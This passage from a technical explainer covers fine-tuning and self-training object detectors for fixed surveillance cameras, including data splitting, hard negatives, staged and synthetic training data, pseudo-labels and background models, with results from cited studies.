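At the home camera, fine-tuning reduced both false positives and missed herons, which changing the threshold alone could not have done. Some of MegaDetector's false positives were probably other animals, because it does not distinguish a heron from a duck. At the other cameras, the detector trained on the home camera missed more herons than the unchanged one and gave slightly fewer false positives, so most of its gains were limited to the view it had trained on. Training on footage from all the cameras helped at every camera, so a site with ten cameras should collect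 footage from all ten.

### Recording and labelling the footage

The installer should fix each camera's position before recording starts, because moving it later changes the background and the apparent size of every object. A good position can also make images from the site look more like the source images. Liu, Li and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tried this in *Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities* to avoid labelling at each new site. They wanted to find damaged forks in the lifts that carry goods between floors. In a laboratory they chose a frontal view with a single fork against the lift wall. The camera took a picture only when a fork crossed a marked area, so that forks would appear in similar positions at every site.

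Liu and colleagues trained three detectors on 5,866 laboratory images, and all three reached an mAP between 94.9% and 96.1% in the laboratory. On 1,089 images from a working warehouse, their false-positive rates were 6.6%, 36.6% and 96.8%. Similar camera views evidently did not prevent high false-positive rates in two of the three, and the laboratory scores did not predict which ones would fail. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the warehouse test with a different view or trigger, so the benefit of either remains unknown. Each detector's accuracy and false-positive rate add up to exactly 100%, which implies that the warehouse images contained no damaged forks and that the test could not measure missed detections. At a second warehouse, wiring blocked the preferred camera position, and they estimated that training would need more than 100,000 images to cover the varied backgrounds there.

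Recordings from the installed cameras should cover day and night, different kinds of weather and, eventually, all seasons. Few operators will wait a year before using a detector. They can start with a few weeks of footage and add more when it first snows or the trees lose their leaves.

Labelling every frame would waste most of the effort because successive frames are nearly identical at 30 frames a second, as *Sampling Strategies for Efficient Training of Deep Learning Object Detection Algorithms* (2025) points out for a video of a robotic gripper. For *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026), researchers filmed 15 scenes with blunt objects at 60 frames a second and picked only 336 frames by hand to avoid duplicates. At a site, a simple method is to take one frame every few minutes and add frames from when something moves or the detector raises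 an alarm.

Annotators then draw a box around every target object in the chosen frames. YOLO networks treat every region without a box as background, as *AGRO* (2025) explains for a pistachio detector, so missing a person both loses a training example and teaches the network to ignore people. For the same reason, frames without targets need no boxes and take little work to add. Once a reviewer confirms that an alarm was false, its frame can go into the training set unchanged, provided it shows no real target elsewhere.

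Annotators can save time by correcting the existing detector's boxes instead of drawing new ones. In the gripper study, researchers produced 797 labelled images this way, changing only boxes that were visibly wrong. But a tired annotator may accept the detector's output and overlook the objects it missed, which are the most useful ones for training.

### Why a random split of frames leaks

Before training, developers set aside some of the labelled images for testing. If they choose these at random, the test will be too easy. Suppose they take one frame per second and assign 80% of the frames to training. For each test frame, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that the frame a second before or after it is in the training set. When that happens, the network has already trained on almost the same image, with the same person in the same place, and can do well by memorising it.

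Sampling frames further apart reduces this leakage but doesn't remove it. A van parked for an hour appears in 60 frames even at one frame a minute. *Satyam* (2018), which describes a system for collecting labels, used that rate for four traffic cameras over a week of daytime footage. The researchers fine-tuned a YOLO detector on 80% of the labelled images and tested it on the other 20%, where AP rose from 52–61% to 73–88%. If they picked the 20% at random, some of the same waiting or parked vehicles were in both sets, and the gain would probably have been smaller on footage from the following week.

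Dividing the footage by time is safer. For example, a developer might train on the first three weeks, use the fourth to choose settings such as the learning rate, and keep the fifth for a single final test. False alarms logged in the fifth week must also stay out of training.

Burkard and colleagues compared two ways of dividing their images by time. They first trained on the earliest images, from winter onwards, and tested on the latest. Then they took the test images from both ends of the period, January and July, and the validation images from the dates next to them. With this second division, the highest validation F1 score for an image classifier tested alongside the detector rose from 0.77 to 0.87. But the validation images changed as well as the training images, so part of the gain may come from easier validation images. The second division is reasonable for their purpose, because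 they wanted a model for all seasons of later years. For a detector trained in summer and put into service in autumn, testing on later images is closer to how it will be used.

### The training loss and its source weight

If training used only the site's images, the network could lose abilities it needs for rare objects, an effect called forgetting. Developers can counter this by mixing in source images. The loss then has two parts:

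L(θ) = L_site(θ) + w L_source(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights. L_site is the average error in boxes and scores on the labelled site images, L_source is the same average on the source images, and w is the source weight. Training uses only the site images when w = 0, but when w is very large it mostly repeats what the network has already learned, and the detector hardly changes.

In practice, w often depends on how many images of each kind go into a training batch, the group of images the optimizer processes before each adjustment. If a batch of 32 has 24 site images and 8 source images, w is 8/24, or 1/3. Merging 500 site images with 100,000 source images would make w 200, and the site images would have almost no influence. No theory gives the best value, so developers try several and keep the one that works best on the validation days.

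Fine-tuning also requires choosing which layers to train. Training only the last layer is quick but leaves the features unchanged, which is a problem if they don't suit the new images. Burkard and colleagues' classifier, which was first trained on general photographs, reached a best F1 score of 0.34 when they trained only the last layer and 0.77 when they trained all the layers. For the heron detector, they kept the first 12 layers fixed and trained the last 11, expecting this to save time and reduce overfitting. MegaDetector had already learned from camera-trap images, so its early features probably needed less change. However, they compared different choices of layers only for the classifier.

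Training should stop when results on the validation days no longer improve. When trained on images from all the cameras, both heron models performed best after one pass through the training set, which contained each heron image many times.

The last step is to compare the old and new detectors at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose that, at a threshold of 0.5, the old detector gives 10 false alarms per camera-day and catches 18 of 20 test events, while the new one gives 1 false alarm and catches 14. To find out which is better, the developer should raise the old detector's threshold until it also gives 1 false alarm. If it then catches only 11 events, the new detector is better at that rate. If it catches 16, raising the threshold works better than fine-tuning.

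### Training on hard negatives

The most direct way to stop a recurring false alarm is to add it to the training set as a hard negative. A common classification loss for each box is −log p if the box contains the object and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't, where p is the detector's score. The network computes p from a raw value z as p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For a background box, the derivative of the loss with respect to z is p. This derivative is 900 times as large for a reflection with a score of 0.9 as for a patch of wall with a score of 0.001, so the reflection has much more effect on the network during training.

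However, an image has about 8,400 candidate boxes. If every box except the reflection's scores 0.001, their combined effect is about 8.4, which outweighs the reflection's 0.9. The reflection may also appear in only a few of the sampled frames. Developers therefore repeat frames with logged false alarms more often than ordinary empty frames.

Training that lowers the score of a false alarm can also lower the score of a real object. Suppose the last layer computes z by multiplying a box's features by a set of weights and adding the results, and the features of an umbrella handle and a gun have equal length and a similarity of 0.8, where 1 would mean identical. If training lowers the handle's z by 4 by changing only those weights, it lowers the gun's z by 3.2. The false alarm disappears because the handle's score falls from 0.88 to 0.12, but the gun's score falls from 0.95 to 0.45, so the detector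 now misses it at a threshold of 0.5. Gun images in the same batches would counteract this drop, and training the earlier layers could make the two sets of features less alike. Without any gun images, nothing in the loss would prevent the drop.

In *A Dataset and System for Real-Time Gun Detection in Surveillance Video*, Qi, Tan and colleagues (2021) used hard negatives from their own deployed cameras. Their detection set has 51,889 images with guns and 154,798 without, and many of the images without guns show objects that their system had mistaken for guns. They call these images very helpful for reducing false positives but report no comparison with a detector trained without them. They also trained a second network to check each detection. Judging by its precision and recall, the best version still accepted about 4% of the 980 test images that showed no gun. They attribute these errors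 to some very hard cases.

### Many negatives, few real events

At one frame per second, a camera records 86,400 frames a day, but at most sites none of them will show a gun, a fire or a drowning. In the earlier illustration, a real gun came into view once every 100 days across 7,000 cameras, or about once every 1,900 years per camera. Even ordinary targets can be scarce. Three of the 23 heron cameras recorded no heron in daylight between late January and mid-July.

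False alarms can therefore fall quickly. A coat stand that sets off the alarm every evening provides hundreds of training images on the first night, and the operator can check within days whether the alarms have stopped. But frames from a single day vary little, so rarer sights such as snow, costumes or a new delivery uniform will cause false alarms later.

Missed detections provide no such feedback. If fine-tuning turned a detector that catches 90% of guns into one that catches 60%, the operator of a site without guns would notice only fewer false alarms. The site loss would not show the change either, because on images without guns, its classification part is lowest when the detector never reports a gun. The problem is much smaller for a detector of people or vehicles, since staff and visitors provide new positive examples every day.

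Repeating the few positives helps only a little. Burkard and colleagues copied their heron images, randomly changing the colours, until herons and empty scenes appeared equally often in training. The classifier's F1 score was 0.94, compared with 0.93 when they instead discarded most of the empty images. A copy with different colours still shows the same bird in the same pose. For rare events, developers use positives from elsewhere, staged events or artificial images.

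### Positives from other places and staged events

Positive examples from other places can show real objects and behaviour, but the cameras and backgrounds differ from those at the site, which can greatly reduce detection. *Real-time gun detection in CCTV* (Salazar González, Zaccaro et al., 2020) trained Faster R-CNN on 2,700 handgun images from a public collection, most of them taken at short or medium range. At a threshold of 0.99, the detector found 80% of the guns in other images from that collection. It found 5% of those in footage from a security camera at the University of Seville.

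The Seville footage came from a mock attack in which people carried handguns and rifles past the university's cameras. Salazar González and colleagues trained detectors on 4,118 frames from two corridor cameras, after first training some of them on computer-generated scenes. They tested each detector on 1,031 frames from a third camera at an entrance, and on 20,260 frames that the same camera had recorded on a normal day without weapons. All results below use a threshold of 0.99.

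| Training images | AP | Weapons found, out of 1,513 | False detections in the weapon-free frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public handgun images | 3.9 | 82 (5%) | 615 |
| Staged attack | 12.7 | 293 (19%) | 492 |
| Both | 12.8 | 309 (20%) | 686 |
| Synthetic images first, then both | 14.6 | 250 (17%) | 209 |
| Synthetic images only | 0.1 | 3 (0.2%) | 241 |

Training on the staged footage more than tripled the number of weapons found and somewhat reduced false detections, but the detector still missed four out of five weapons. The weapons were often small, blurred or partly hidden. Misses were counted per frame, so the detector may have caught a larger share of the people carrying weapons. None of the training images came from the entrance camera, and footage from it would probably have helped. But all three cameras recorded the same mock attack, presumably with many of the same people and weapons,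 which made the test easier than a real attack by a stranger.

Footage staged at the site has the right camera, background and object size, but realistic behaviour is harder to reproduce. *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (2020) criticizes the Seville images for showing poses that would be unnatural in a real attack. *CCTV-Gun* (2023), a benchmark built from real surveillance images, points out that models trained on the Seville data still needed to be tested on footage of real crimes.

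Research on falls shows more clearly how much staging can mislead, because videos of real accidents are available. *OmniFall* (Schneider, Marinov and colleagues, 2025) trained the same video network separately on seven sets of staged falls. It tested each version on staged falls from its own set and on genuine accidents from a collection of 818 internet videos, most of which were reserved for testing. The version trained on the largest set, CMDFall, detected 91% of staged falls and 51% of real ones. The version trained on CaucaFall detected 100% of staged falls and 8% of real ones. Staging accounts for only part of the loss, because many of the accident videos also have moving cameras or outdoor scenes. Unlike object detectors, these networks classify video clips and draw no boxes.

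Still, several differences between staged and real falls come from the acting. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026), which tested general-purpose AI models on thermal video of staged falls, notes that older people's real falls are slower and more varied, and often happen at night, beside furniture or in bathrooms. In its laboratory recordings, the performers got up within seconds, so the model classified several falls as deliberate. In OmniFall, the CMDFall version recognized 92% of people lying on the floor after a staged fall but only 10% after a real accident. *Unrepresentative video data* (2018) compared head speed in staged and real falls and found that only some of the staged falls were representative of real ones.

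More varied training footage helps. When Schneider and colleagues trained on eight staged sets together, the F1 score for real falls was 61%, compared with 52% for CMDFall alone, with only slightly more footage. For a site, this favours many short performances by different people, with different clothes, objects, distances and lighting, over a long recording of one actor. The test should use actors and recording days absent from the training set, for the same reason that it should use later days of ordinary footage.

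### Pasted and synthetic objects

A developer can also cut an object out of one photograph and paste it into a frame from the site, or render a whole scene with a game engine. The software records where it places the object, so nobody has to draw the box by hand. The site's background is real in a pasted image, but the light on the object, its edges and its blur may not match. A pasted gun may also appear beside a hand instead of in it. A network can learn to detect these flaws instead of the object. The review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) lists differences in object appearance, sensors, backgrounds and scene composition among the reasons detectors trained on synthetic images often do much worse on real ones.

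Training on synthetic images alone failed almost completely in Seville. One such detector gave only 26 false detections on the weapon-free day, the fewest of any detector, but found just 2 of the 1,513 weapons. Training on synthetic images before real ones cut false detections by 70%, from 686 to 209, but also reduced the number of weapons found from 309 to 250. Much of the drop in false detections could come from lower confidence scores overall, and a higher threshold would also have achieved that drop. AP rose by 1.8 points, so the ranking of the boxes improved somewhat. Salazar González and colleagues did not compare the detectors at equal false-alarm rates.

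Other experiments suggest that synthetic images work better when added to real images than when they replace them. *Towards automatic smoke detector inspection* (2026) describes networks that find ceiling-mounted smoke detectors in industrial buildings. Training the networks only on renders and studio photographs pasted into real backgrounds was inadequate, but combining these images with real ones improved the results. In *Self-Supervised Data Generation for Precision Agriculture* (2025), pasted objects improved a detector whose other labels came from a model instead of a person.

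However, the benefit is not dependable. *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection* (Félix, Dehban and Ventura, 2026) started with 200 real labelled images in each of six datasets and added 50, 100 or 200 images in which an image generator had redrawn some of the objects. It used validation images to choose how many to add for each dataset. On the final test, mAP (averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95) rose on four datasets, by up to 10.2 points for medical scans, and fell on two. The largest fall, 2.8 points, was on road traffic, where every number tried had made the validation results worse. Removing images with visible editing faults didn't reliably help, and standard measures of image quality didn't reliably track changes in the detector's performance.

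*RailSyn* (2026), which generates images of obstacles on railway tracks, states the appropriate test for synthetic images: a detector trained on real and synthetic images should do better on real scenes not used in training than one trained on the real images alone. A site that has never had a real event can approximate this test by using staged events as the real scenes, but the test then has all the limits of staging.

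### How many labelled images a site needs

In *Training Domain Specific Models for Energy-Efficient Object Detection*, Yoshioka, Lee and Horowitz (2018) measured how accuracy changes as the training set grows (the learning curve) for five fixed cameras. They recorded two hours from each camera at one frame per second, trained a small Faster R-CNN on images from the first hour and tested it on the second. One series of training sets used the first frames in order, and the other used the frames on which the small network did worst. The table shows the results averaged over the five cameras.

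| Training frames per camera | Mean accuracy, first frames | Mean accuracy, hardest frames |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 55.9 | 68.4 |
| 128 | 62.6 | 72.0 |
| 256 | 64.4 | 74.3 |
| 512 | 69.3 | 76.2 |
| 3,600 (all) | 78.0 | 78.0 |

Without site training, the same network averaged 54.5. The first 64 frames, which cover about a minute, hardly improved on that, whereas 64 well-chosen frames achieved more than half of the total gain. With the hardest frames, the curve was already flattening at 256. (Elsewhere the paper gives 74.3 as the average after training on all the frames, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.)

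The experiment provides limited evidence about human labelling because a larger network supplied all the labels. These included the test labels, so accuracy here means agreement with that network. Yoshioka and colleagues cut training time from 110 minutes to about 7 by training on the 256 hardest frames, but they needed labels for all 3,600 frames to find them. A human annotator would have had to label every frame first.

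Active learning is meant to identify useful frames before anyone labels them. *Portable Active Learning for Object Detection* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the software selects a batch of unlabelled images, people label them, and the detector trains on all the labels so far. A common way to choose the batch is to select the images for which the detector's predictions are least certain.

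*Active and Incremental Learning with Weak Supervision* (2020) tested such a system on camera-trap images. Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 78.7% after people labelled 512 of 5,000 available images. On images that contained animals, it rose from 25.4% to 42.6% after the first 32 labels and reached 58.5% after all 512, so the first 32 labels raised accuracy more than the next 480. Any set of labelled images would have produced some of this gain. *Uncertainty Aware Active Learning for Reconfiguration of Pre-trained Deep Object-Detection Networks* (2023) reports that selecting video frames by uncertainty significantly reduced the number of labels needed, but it leaves open whether the resulting detector works on other data. Uncertainty is also a poor way to find objects for which the detector proposes no box, and such objects caused many of the misses described in the previous section.

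The number of images needed varies with the detector. *Does YOLO26 Truly Offer Advantages Over Its Predecessors for Edge Deployment?* (2026) trained 12 YOLO models on images from fish farming. Four reached an mAP of 90% at an IoU threshold of 0.5 with 400 images, and six reached it with 700. Some fell short even with 1,000. Beyond 1,000 images, accuracy improved little and training took much longer. Burkard and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 1,000 images per class for high recall on camera traps.

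Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argue in *Box-Level Active Detection* that labelling budgets should count boxes rather than images, because counting images misjudges the human effort and favours crowded scenes. If a box takes 10 seconds to draw, 500 frames with one person each take about 1.4 hours, while 500 frames of a station hall with 15 people each take about 21 hours. Confirming a logged false alarm takes a few seconds and requires no drawing.

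For common objects, a few hundred varied frames per camera are therefore a reasonable first batch, with more added if results on later days are still improving. A flat curve shows only that more frames stopped helping under the conditions tested. Yoshioka and colleagues tested on the hour after training, so their curve could flatten without any images of rain or darkness. AP can also stop rising while rare false alarms continue, because a reflection that appears once a day hardly affects the score. None of these experiments varied the number of examples of real guns or fires from a site, so they provide no estimate of how many a detector would need.

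## Adapting without labels

A site camera records far more video than anyone will label, so researchers have tried to adapt detectors using unlabelled footage alone. The most common method is self-training, which trains the detector on its own confident detections, called pseudo-labels. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Object Detectors* (2021) describes self-training as one of the simplest ways to adapt a detector. Gaidon and Zen had already used this idea in *Self-Learning Camera* (2014), starting with generic detectors that made few false detections but missed many objects. They attached trackers to the objects found and used those trackers to derive a detector adapted to the video stream.

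Self-training avoids the labelling work described in the previous section, but the detector trains on its own mistakes as well as its correct detections. How well the detector adapts depends on how many of those mistakes the other steps remove.

### From site video to pseudo-labels

The software first runs the existing detector on recorded frames and keeps every box whose score passes a threshold. In *Automatic adaptation of object detectors to new domains using self-training*, RoyChowdhury, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2019) used a threshold of 0.5 for faces in surveillance video and 0.8 for pedestrians filmed from cars. They chose these values by looking at a handful of unlabelled videos. A higher threshold lets through fewer false detections but leaves more real objects without a label.

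Tracking then recovers some of the objects the detector missed. Suppose a person's detection score drops from 0.83 in one frame to 0.32 in the next, after they turn away from the camera. A tracker searches nearby in the second frame for the best match to the person's appearance in the first, and adds a box there. Zhang and Hoai (2023), in *Object Detection with Self-Supervised Scene Adaptation*, track both forwards and backwards in time. Someone walking towards the camera is larger and sharper in later frames, so a tracker working backwards from those frames has more detail to match. They stop each track after two seconds, before it can drift onto something else. RoyChowdhury and colleagues discard tracks shorter than ten frames, because these often start from a false detection.

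Detection and tracking often put several boxes on one object. Zhang and Hoai link any two boxes in a frame that have the same class and overlap by more than a set threshold. They treat each linked group as one object and keep only the box with the most links. For example, if box A is linked to both B and C, but B and C overlap too little to be linked to each other, they keep A and remove B and C.

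The last step is to retrain the detector as in labelled fine-tuning, usually with labelled source images mixed in. The training can give doubtful boxes less weight. RoyChowdhury and colleagues replace the usual label of 1 for an object with a soft label,

ỹ = λs + (1 − λ),

where s is the detector's score, or the threshold if only the tracker found the object, and λ sets how far to trust s. With λ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5, a detection with a score of 0.78 gets a label of 0.89 and a tracker-only box gets 0.75. In another version, tracker-only boxes get a label of 1 and the others keep the detector's own score. This directs the training towards objects the detector had missed while holding its other scores steady. They report that soft labels worked better than labels of 1.

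### Why a missed object can stay missed

If neither the detector nor the tracker finds a person, training treats that person as background, just as it does when an annotator overlooks someone. *MSPL* (2025) describes the same effect in detectors that search for classes named in text, where the network learns unlabelled objects as part of the background. *Parameterized Prompt for Incremental Object Detection* (2025) reports that detectors that learn new classes one after another forget the old classes more when training treats unlabelled objects of those classes as background.

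The loss from the previous section does the most harm to missed objects with relatively high scores. For a region labelled as background, it pushes the raw value z down with a strength equal to the score p. A crouching person with a score of 0.001 is barely affected and stays missed. For a person with a score of 0.3, the push is 300 times as strong. If training lowers that person's z by 2, the score falls to about 0.05. An operator could have caught this person before training by lowering the alarm threshold to 0.25, but not afterwards.

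Repeated rounds can make the error permanent. Suppose a person in a wheelchair scores above the 0.5 threshold in 40% of frames, and the network's features are much the same in all of them. The network is then trained on nearly identical examples, 40% labelled "person" and 60% labelled background. The average loss, −0.4 log p − 0.6 log(1 − p), is lowest at p = 0.4, so every frame now scores about 0.4. None passes the threshold, and the second round labels all of them as background. False alarms can grow in the same way. If a coat stand passes the threshold in 60% of frames, its score moves to about 0.6 in every frame, and the second round always labels it as a person. Real frames differ more than this, so their scores would not converge so exactly.

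Tracking helps detect the person in the wheelchair because it can fill in the frames between confident detections. However, it needs at least one such detection to start from, and it follows a wrongly detected coat stand just as reliably. Zhang and Hoai point out that their duplicate removal neither deletes false positives nor restores missed objects.

Self-training can also change box quality. In *Decoupled Pipeline with Proposal Reranking and Score Fusion* (2026), on marine animal detection, a detector trained on pseudo-labels found more objects but drew looser boxes. Looser boxes would reduce scores on a benchmark with strict overlap thresholds more than they would affect an alarm.

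### Teacher-student training

When self-training runs in separate rounds, one bad round supplies bad labels to the next. Teacher-student training replaces the rounds with a gradual process. It keeps two copies of the detector, a teacher that produces the pseudo-labels and a student that trains on them. The student's weights θ_S change through ordinary training steps. After each step, the teacher's weights θ_T move slightly towards them:

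θ_T ← αθ_T + (1 − α)θ_S

*Context Aware Grounded Teacher for Source Free Object Detection* (Ashraf, Manna and colleagues, 2025) sets α to 0.9996 and accepts teacher boxes with scores above 0.8. At that α, each step moves the teacher's weights 0.04% of the way to the student's. If the student's weights shift and stay shifted, the teacher takes on about 4% of the change after 100 steps and 98% after 10,000. The averaging therefore filters out brief disturbances but not lasting ones, such as those caused by a kind of object that the teacher always misses.

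The two copies also receive different versions of each frame. The teacher gets a lightly altered image, for example a mirrored one, while the student gets one with changed colours or added blur. The student is trained to predict the same boxes as the teacher, so it can learn to detect objects in poor images that nobody has labelled.

### Feature alignment and source-free adaptation

Feature alignment trains the detector, without pseudo-labels, to produce similar features for source and site images. A small additional network learns to classify whether an image comes from the source or the site, using the detector's features. The detector's layers learn to make the two kinds of features indistinguishable, while the detector continues to learn from labelled source images. If this works, the last layers receive features at the new site similar to those they were trained on. But alignment only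 makes the features similar overall, so it may match people at the site with other upright shapes in the source rather than with people. RoyChowdhury and colleagues also consider this kind of training difficult in practice without labelled target images to check it on.

Alignment and ordinary self-training usually need the source images, which a vendor may be unable to share because of privacy or size. Source-free adaptation uses only the trained detector and unlabelled site footage, often in a teacher-student arrangement. Ashraf and colleagues explain that without labelled source images to anchor training, errors in the pseudo-labels can build up in the student and then corrupt the teacher.

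### Modelling the background of a fixed camera

A fixed camera offers information that a collection of unrelated photographs lacks, because the same background appears in almost every frame. Zhang and Hoai use the pseudo-labels to reconstruct an image of the empty scene. For each frame I, they make a mask M that is 0 inside every box and 1 elsewhere. The background image is then

B = Σ(I × M) / ΣM,

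calculated separately for each pixel over a series of frames. It averages a pixel's values only from the frames in which no box covers it.

For example, suppose a pixel has the values 0.40, 0.42, 0.90, 0.41 and 0.41 in five frames, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and that a person in a white coat covers it in the third frame. If the detector draws a box around the person, the background value is the mean of the other four values, 0.41. If the detector misses the person, the background value is the mean of all five, 0.51.

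A parked car may hide part of the ground in every frame. Zhang and Hoai fill in the hidden part with an inpainting program, which guesses the missing pixels from those around them. They also rebuild the background at regular intervals because the light changes.

The detector then receives the difference between the current frame and the background as a second image,

(I − B + 1) × 0.5.

Zhang and Hoai call this the object mask. Pixels that match the background have a value of 0.5, a mid-grey. In the example, the white coat has a value of (0.90 − 0.41 + 1) × 0.5 = 0.745, so it stands out from the grey. The best of the three designs they tested passes the original frame and the object mask through the feature layers separately and averages the resulting grids. This takes more computation for every frame the camera processes. Before adapting to any site, they trained this modified detector on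 COCO. COCO contains still photographs, with no series of frames to average, so they paired each photograph with a background image in which the inpainting program had painted over the labelled objects.

This method can also hide missed objects. One missed pedestrian hardly affects an average over thousands of frames. But if the detector never finds a guard who sits at the same desk throughout the recording, the guard becomes part of B, and the object mask is grey where the guard sits, as if the chair were empty.

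The fixed view also helps create additional training images. Zhang and Hoai cut objects out of one frame and paste them at the same position in another frame from the same camera. Each pasted object is therefore the right size for its distance and matches its surroundings better than one placed at random.

### The Scenes100 test

Zhang and Hoai tested these methods on Scenes100, which they built because no existing collection had long enough recordings from fixed cameras. It has 100 videos of indoor and outdoor live streams from 16 countries, each at least two hours long. The methods adapt a detector on the first hour and a half of each video, without labels. Annotators drew about 840 boxes per video around people and vehicles in frames from the rest.

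The base Faster R-CNN detector had an AP, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, of 51.3 on COCO photographs and 41.1 on Scenes100. Zhang and Hoai adapted a separate copy of the detector to each camera, using the same settings throughout, then did the same with six existing methods.

| Method | Main technique | Change in AP | Change in AP at an IoU limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Hoai | Two-way tracking, background model, pasted objects | +3.76 | +4.45 |
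| Self-Train | Pseudo-labels with one-way tracking | +0.80 | +0.24 |
| LODS | Source-free, with a moving-average teacher | +0.45 | +1.28 |
| TIA | Feature alignment | −0.32 | −0.37 |
| Adaptive Teacher | Teacher-student training and feature alignment | −0.75 | −1.11 |
| STAC | Pseudo-labels with strongly altered images | −1.26 | −5.12 |
| H2FA R-CNN | Feature alignment at several layers | −3.10 | −4.97 |

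Four of the six existing methods made the detector worse. RoyChowdhury and colleagues' Self-Train and LODS each improved it slightly, but LODS became much worse when trained for more than 1,000 steps. An operator without labelled frames would have no reliable way to notice this decline. Zhang and Hoai used the settings recommended for each method's original task, and they acknowledge that the alignment methods may need careful tuning for individual scenes.

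Zhang and Hoai's own method recovered a little over a third of the gap between Scenes100 and COCO, and most of the gain came from the fixed view. Pseudo-labels alone raised AP by 0.95 points, hardly more than Self-Train. Adding pasted objects raised the gain to 1.72, adding the background model instead raised it to 3.40, and using both raised it to 3.76. The existing methods had no access to the background image, so the comparison is weaker evidence of which form of self-training is best than the table suggests. Part of the gain may also come from the modified network itself. Zhang and Hoai measured every change against the plain detector and always applied pseudo-labels, so their comparison does not include the modified network without site training.

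The test also favours adaptation because its frames begin where the training video ends, so the light has barely changed and some of the same parked cars are probably still there. Zhang and Hoai also excluded distant parts of the view where objects were too small to judge, which removes many of the people a detector is most likely to miss. They report only AP, which does not show how many false alarms each camera would raise, or how many people it would miss, at a chosen threshold.

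### Smaller and newer detectors

In his master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Self-Supervised Fixed-Scene Adaptation for Object-Detection in Real-Time Surveillance*, Justad (2026) repeated the test with two sizes each of YOLO11 and RF-DETR, detectors that could run inside a camera. He did the work with Axis Communications, a surveillance camera maker. For each scene in Scenes100, he trained for two passes on 9,000 frames of adaptation video, keeping the backbone fixed.

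The thesis compares several sources of pseudo-labels. The simplest keeps the detector's own boxes with scores of at least 0.5. A more elaborate version also runs the detector on overlapping sections of the full-resolution frame, so that small objects keep their detail. It then tracks objects forward and backward in time, and can accept a box with a score as low as 0.01 if it continues an existing track. A third source is SAM3, a much larger model that finds and tracks objects named in a text prompt.

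The table shows the results of fine-tuning without a background model. The first number in each cell is average precision (AP), weighted by how many people and vehicles each scene contains. The second is average recall, the share of objects found when counting up to 100 boxes per image.

| Detector | Unadapted | Own boxes only | Own boxes, sections and tracking | SAM3 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
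| YOLO11-nano | 0.241 / 0.341 | 0.166 / 0.188 | 0.298 / 0.349 | 0.375 / 0.434 |
| YOLO11-large | 0.423 / 0.493 | 0.306 / 0.320 | 0.444 / 0.467 | 0.472 / 0.514 |
| RF-DETR-nano | 0.411 / 0.503 | 0.372 / 0.457 | 0.437 / 0.527 | 0.466 / 0.530 |
| RF-DETR-medium | 0.454 / 0.535 | 0.440 / 0.514 | 0.478 / 0.558 | 0.476 / 0.539 |

Training on a detector's own boxes lowered both AP and average recall in all four cases. The loss of recall would be expected if training had treated objects without a pseudo-label as background. Looser boxes can also lower average recall and may have contributed. Justad also reset the detectors' final layers before training, which could have caused some of the decline. But he did the same before training on SAM3 labels, and average recall then rose in all four detectors, so label quality must account for much of the difference.

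With sections and tracking, every detector gained AP instead of losing it. But YOLO11-large's average recall was still below its original value, 0.467 against 0.493. The adapted detector therefore found fewer objects, which AP alone would not show.

YOLO11-nano's rise from 0.241 to 0.375 is the largest in the thesis, but the small detector learned from labels made by SAM3, a far larger and better model, rather than from its own. A site could produce such labels on a server and still run the small detector in the camera. Labels from large general models also contain errors. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) lists wrong class names, boxes around objects that don't exist and inaccurate coordinates among the faults of labels from models that accept any class name.

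The results for RF-DETR-medium are better evidence for self-training. With its own boxes, sections, tracking and a background model, its weighted AP rose from 0.454 to 0.491. This gain of 3.8 points is close to the one Zhang and Hoai found with an older detector. RF-DETR-medium's gain came from people, whose AP rose from 0.310 to 0.374, while the AP for vehicles fell slightly, from 0.515 to 0.505. The background model helped both sizes of RF-DETR with every label source, by a median of 0.5 to 1.3 points per scene. It gave YOLO11-nano little or no benefit and made YOLO11-large slightly worse with three of the four label sources, including one that combined two large detectors.

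The scores behind these averages vary widely between scenes. In one scene, the adapted YOLO11-nano reached 0.512, close to the 0.520 of the unadapted YOLO11-large, which has about ten times as many parameters. In another, with crowds of small figures far from the camera, the best of the adapted detectors reached only 0.22, and the worst, a YOLO11-nano, detected nothing.

### From summer to winter

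Justad also tested whether the gains would last into another season by running detectors adapted to one summer scene on winter versions of its test frames. He made these with Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro, which he instructed not to move, add or remove any people or cars. It still did so in some frames, so he had to correct their labels by hand. The winter set contained 344 people, compared with 485 in the summer set, which may be one reason even the unadapted detectors scored higher on it. The fair comparison is therefore between adapted and unadapted detectors within each season. The table gives the relative change in weighted AP after training on SAM3 labels.

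| Detector | Summer, fine-tuning only | Winter, fine-tuning only | Summer, with background model | Winter, with background model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11-nano | +37.0% | +2.4% | +37.5% | +0.9% |
| YOLO11-large | +12.1% | −1.1% | +13.5% | −5.1% |
| RF-DETR-nano | +17.5% | +14.1% | +22.6% | +8.2% |
| RF-DETR-medium | +6.2% | +1.9% | +12.7% | −1.3% |

In summer, 23 combinations of detector, label source and training method beat the unadapted detector. All 23 lost at least some of that advantage in winter, and 14 did worse than the unadapted detector, one of them by only 0.03%. RF-DETR-nano was the only detector for which every version that improved in summer was still ahead in winter.

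Compared with fine-tuning alone, adding the background model raised AP for both RF-DETR detectors in summer and lowered it in winter, with all four sources of labels. Justad suggests that the background model made the detectors too dependent on the particular background. A related problem would arise at a site that did not update its background image, because after the first snowfall most of the ground would differ from the stored image and no longer appear as plain grey in the object mask.

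This evidence is limited because Justad tested a single scene and trained each combination only once, so chance could account for some of the smaller differences. An image generator may also leave traces that affect detectors differently from real snow. But the advantage shrank in all 23 cases, so it is risky to assume that a detector adapted in July will still be the better choice in January.

### Misses at a fixed false-positive rate

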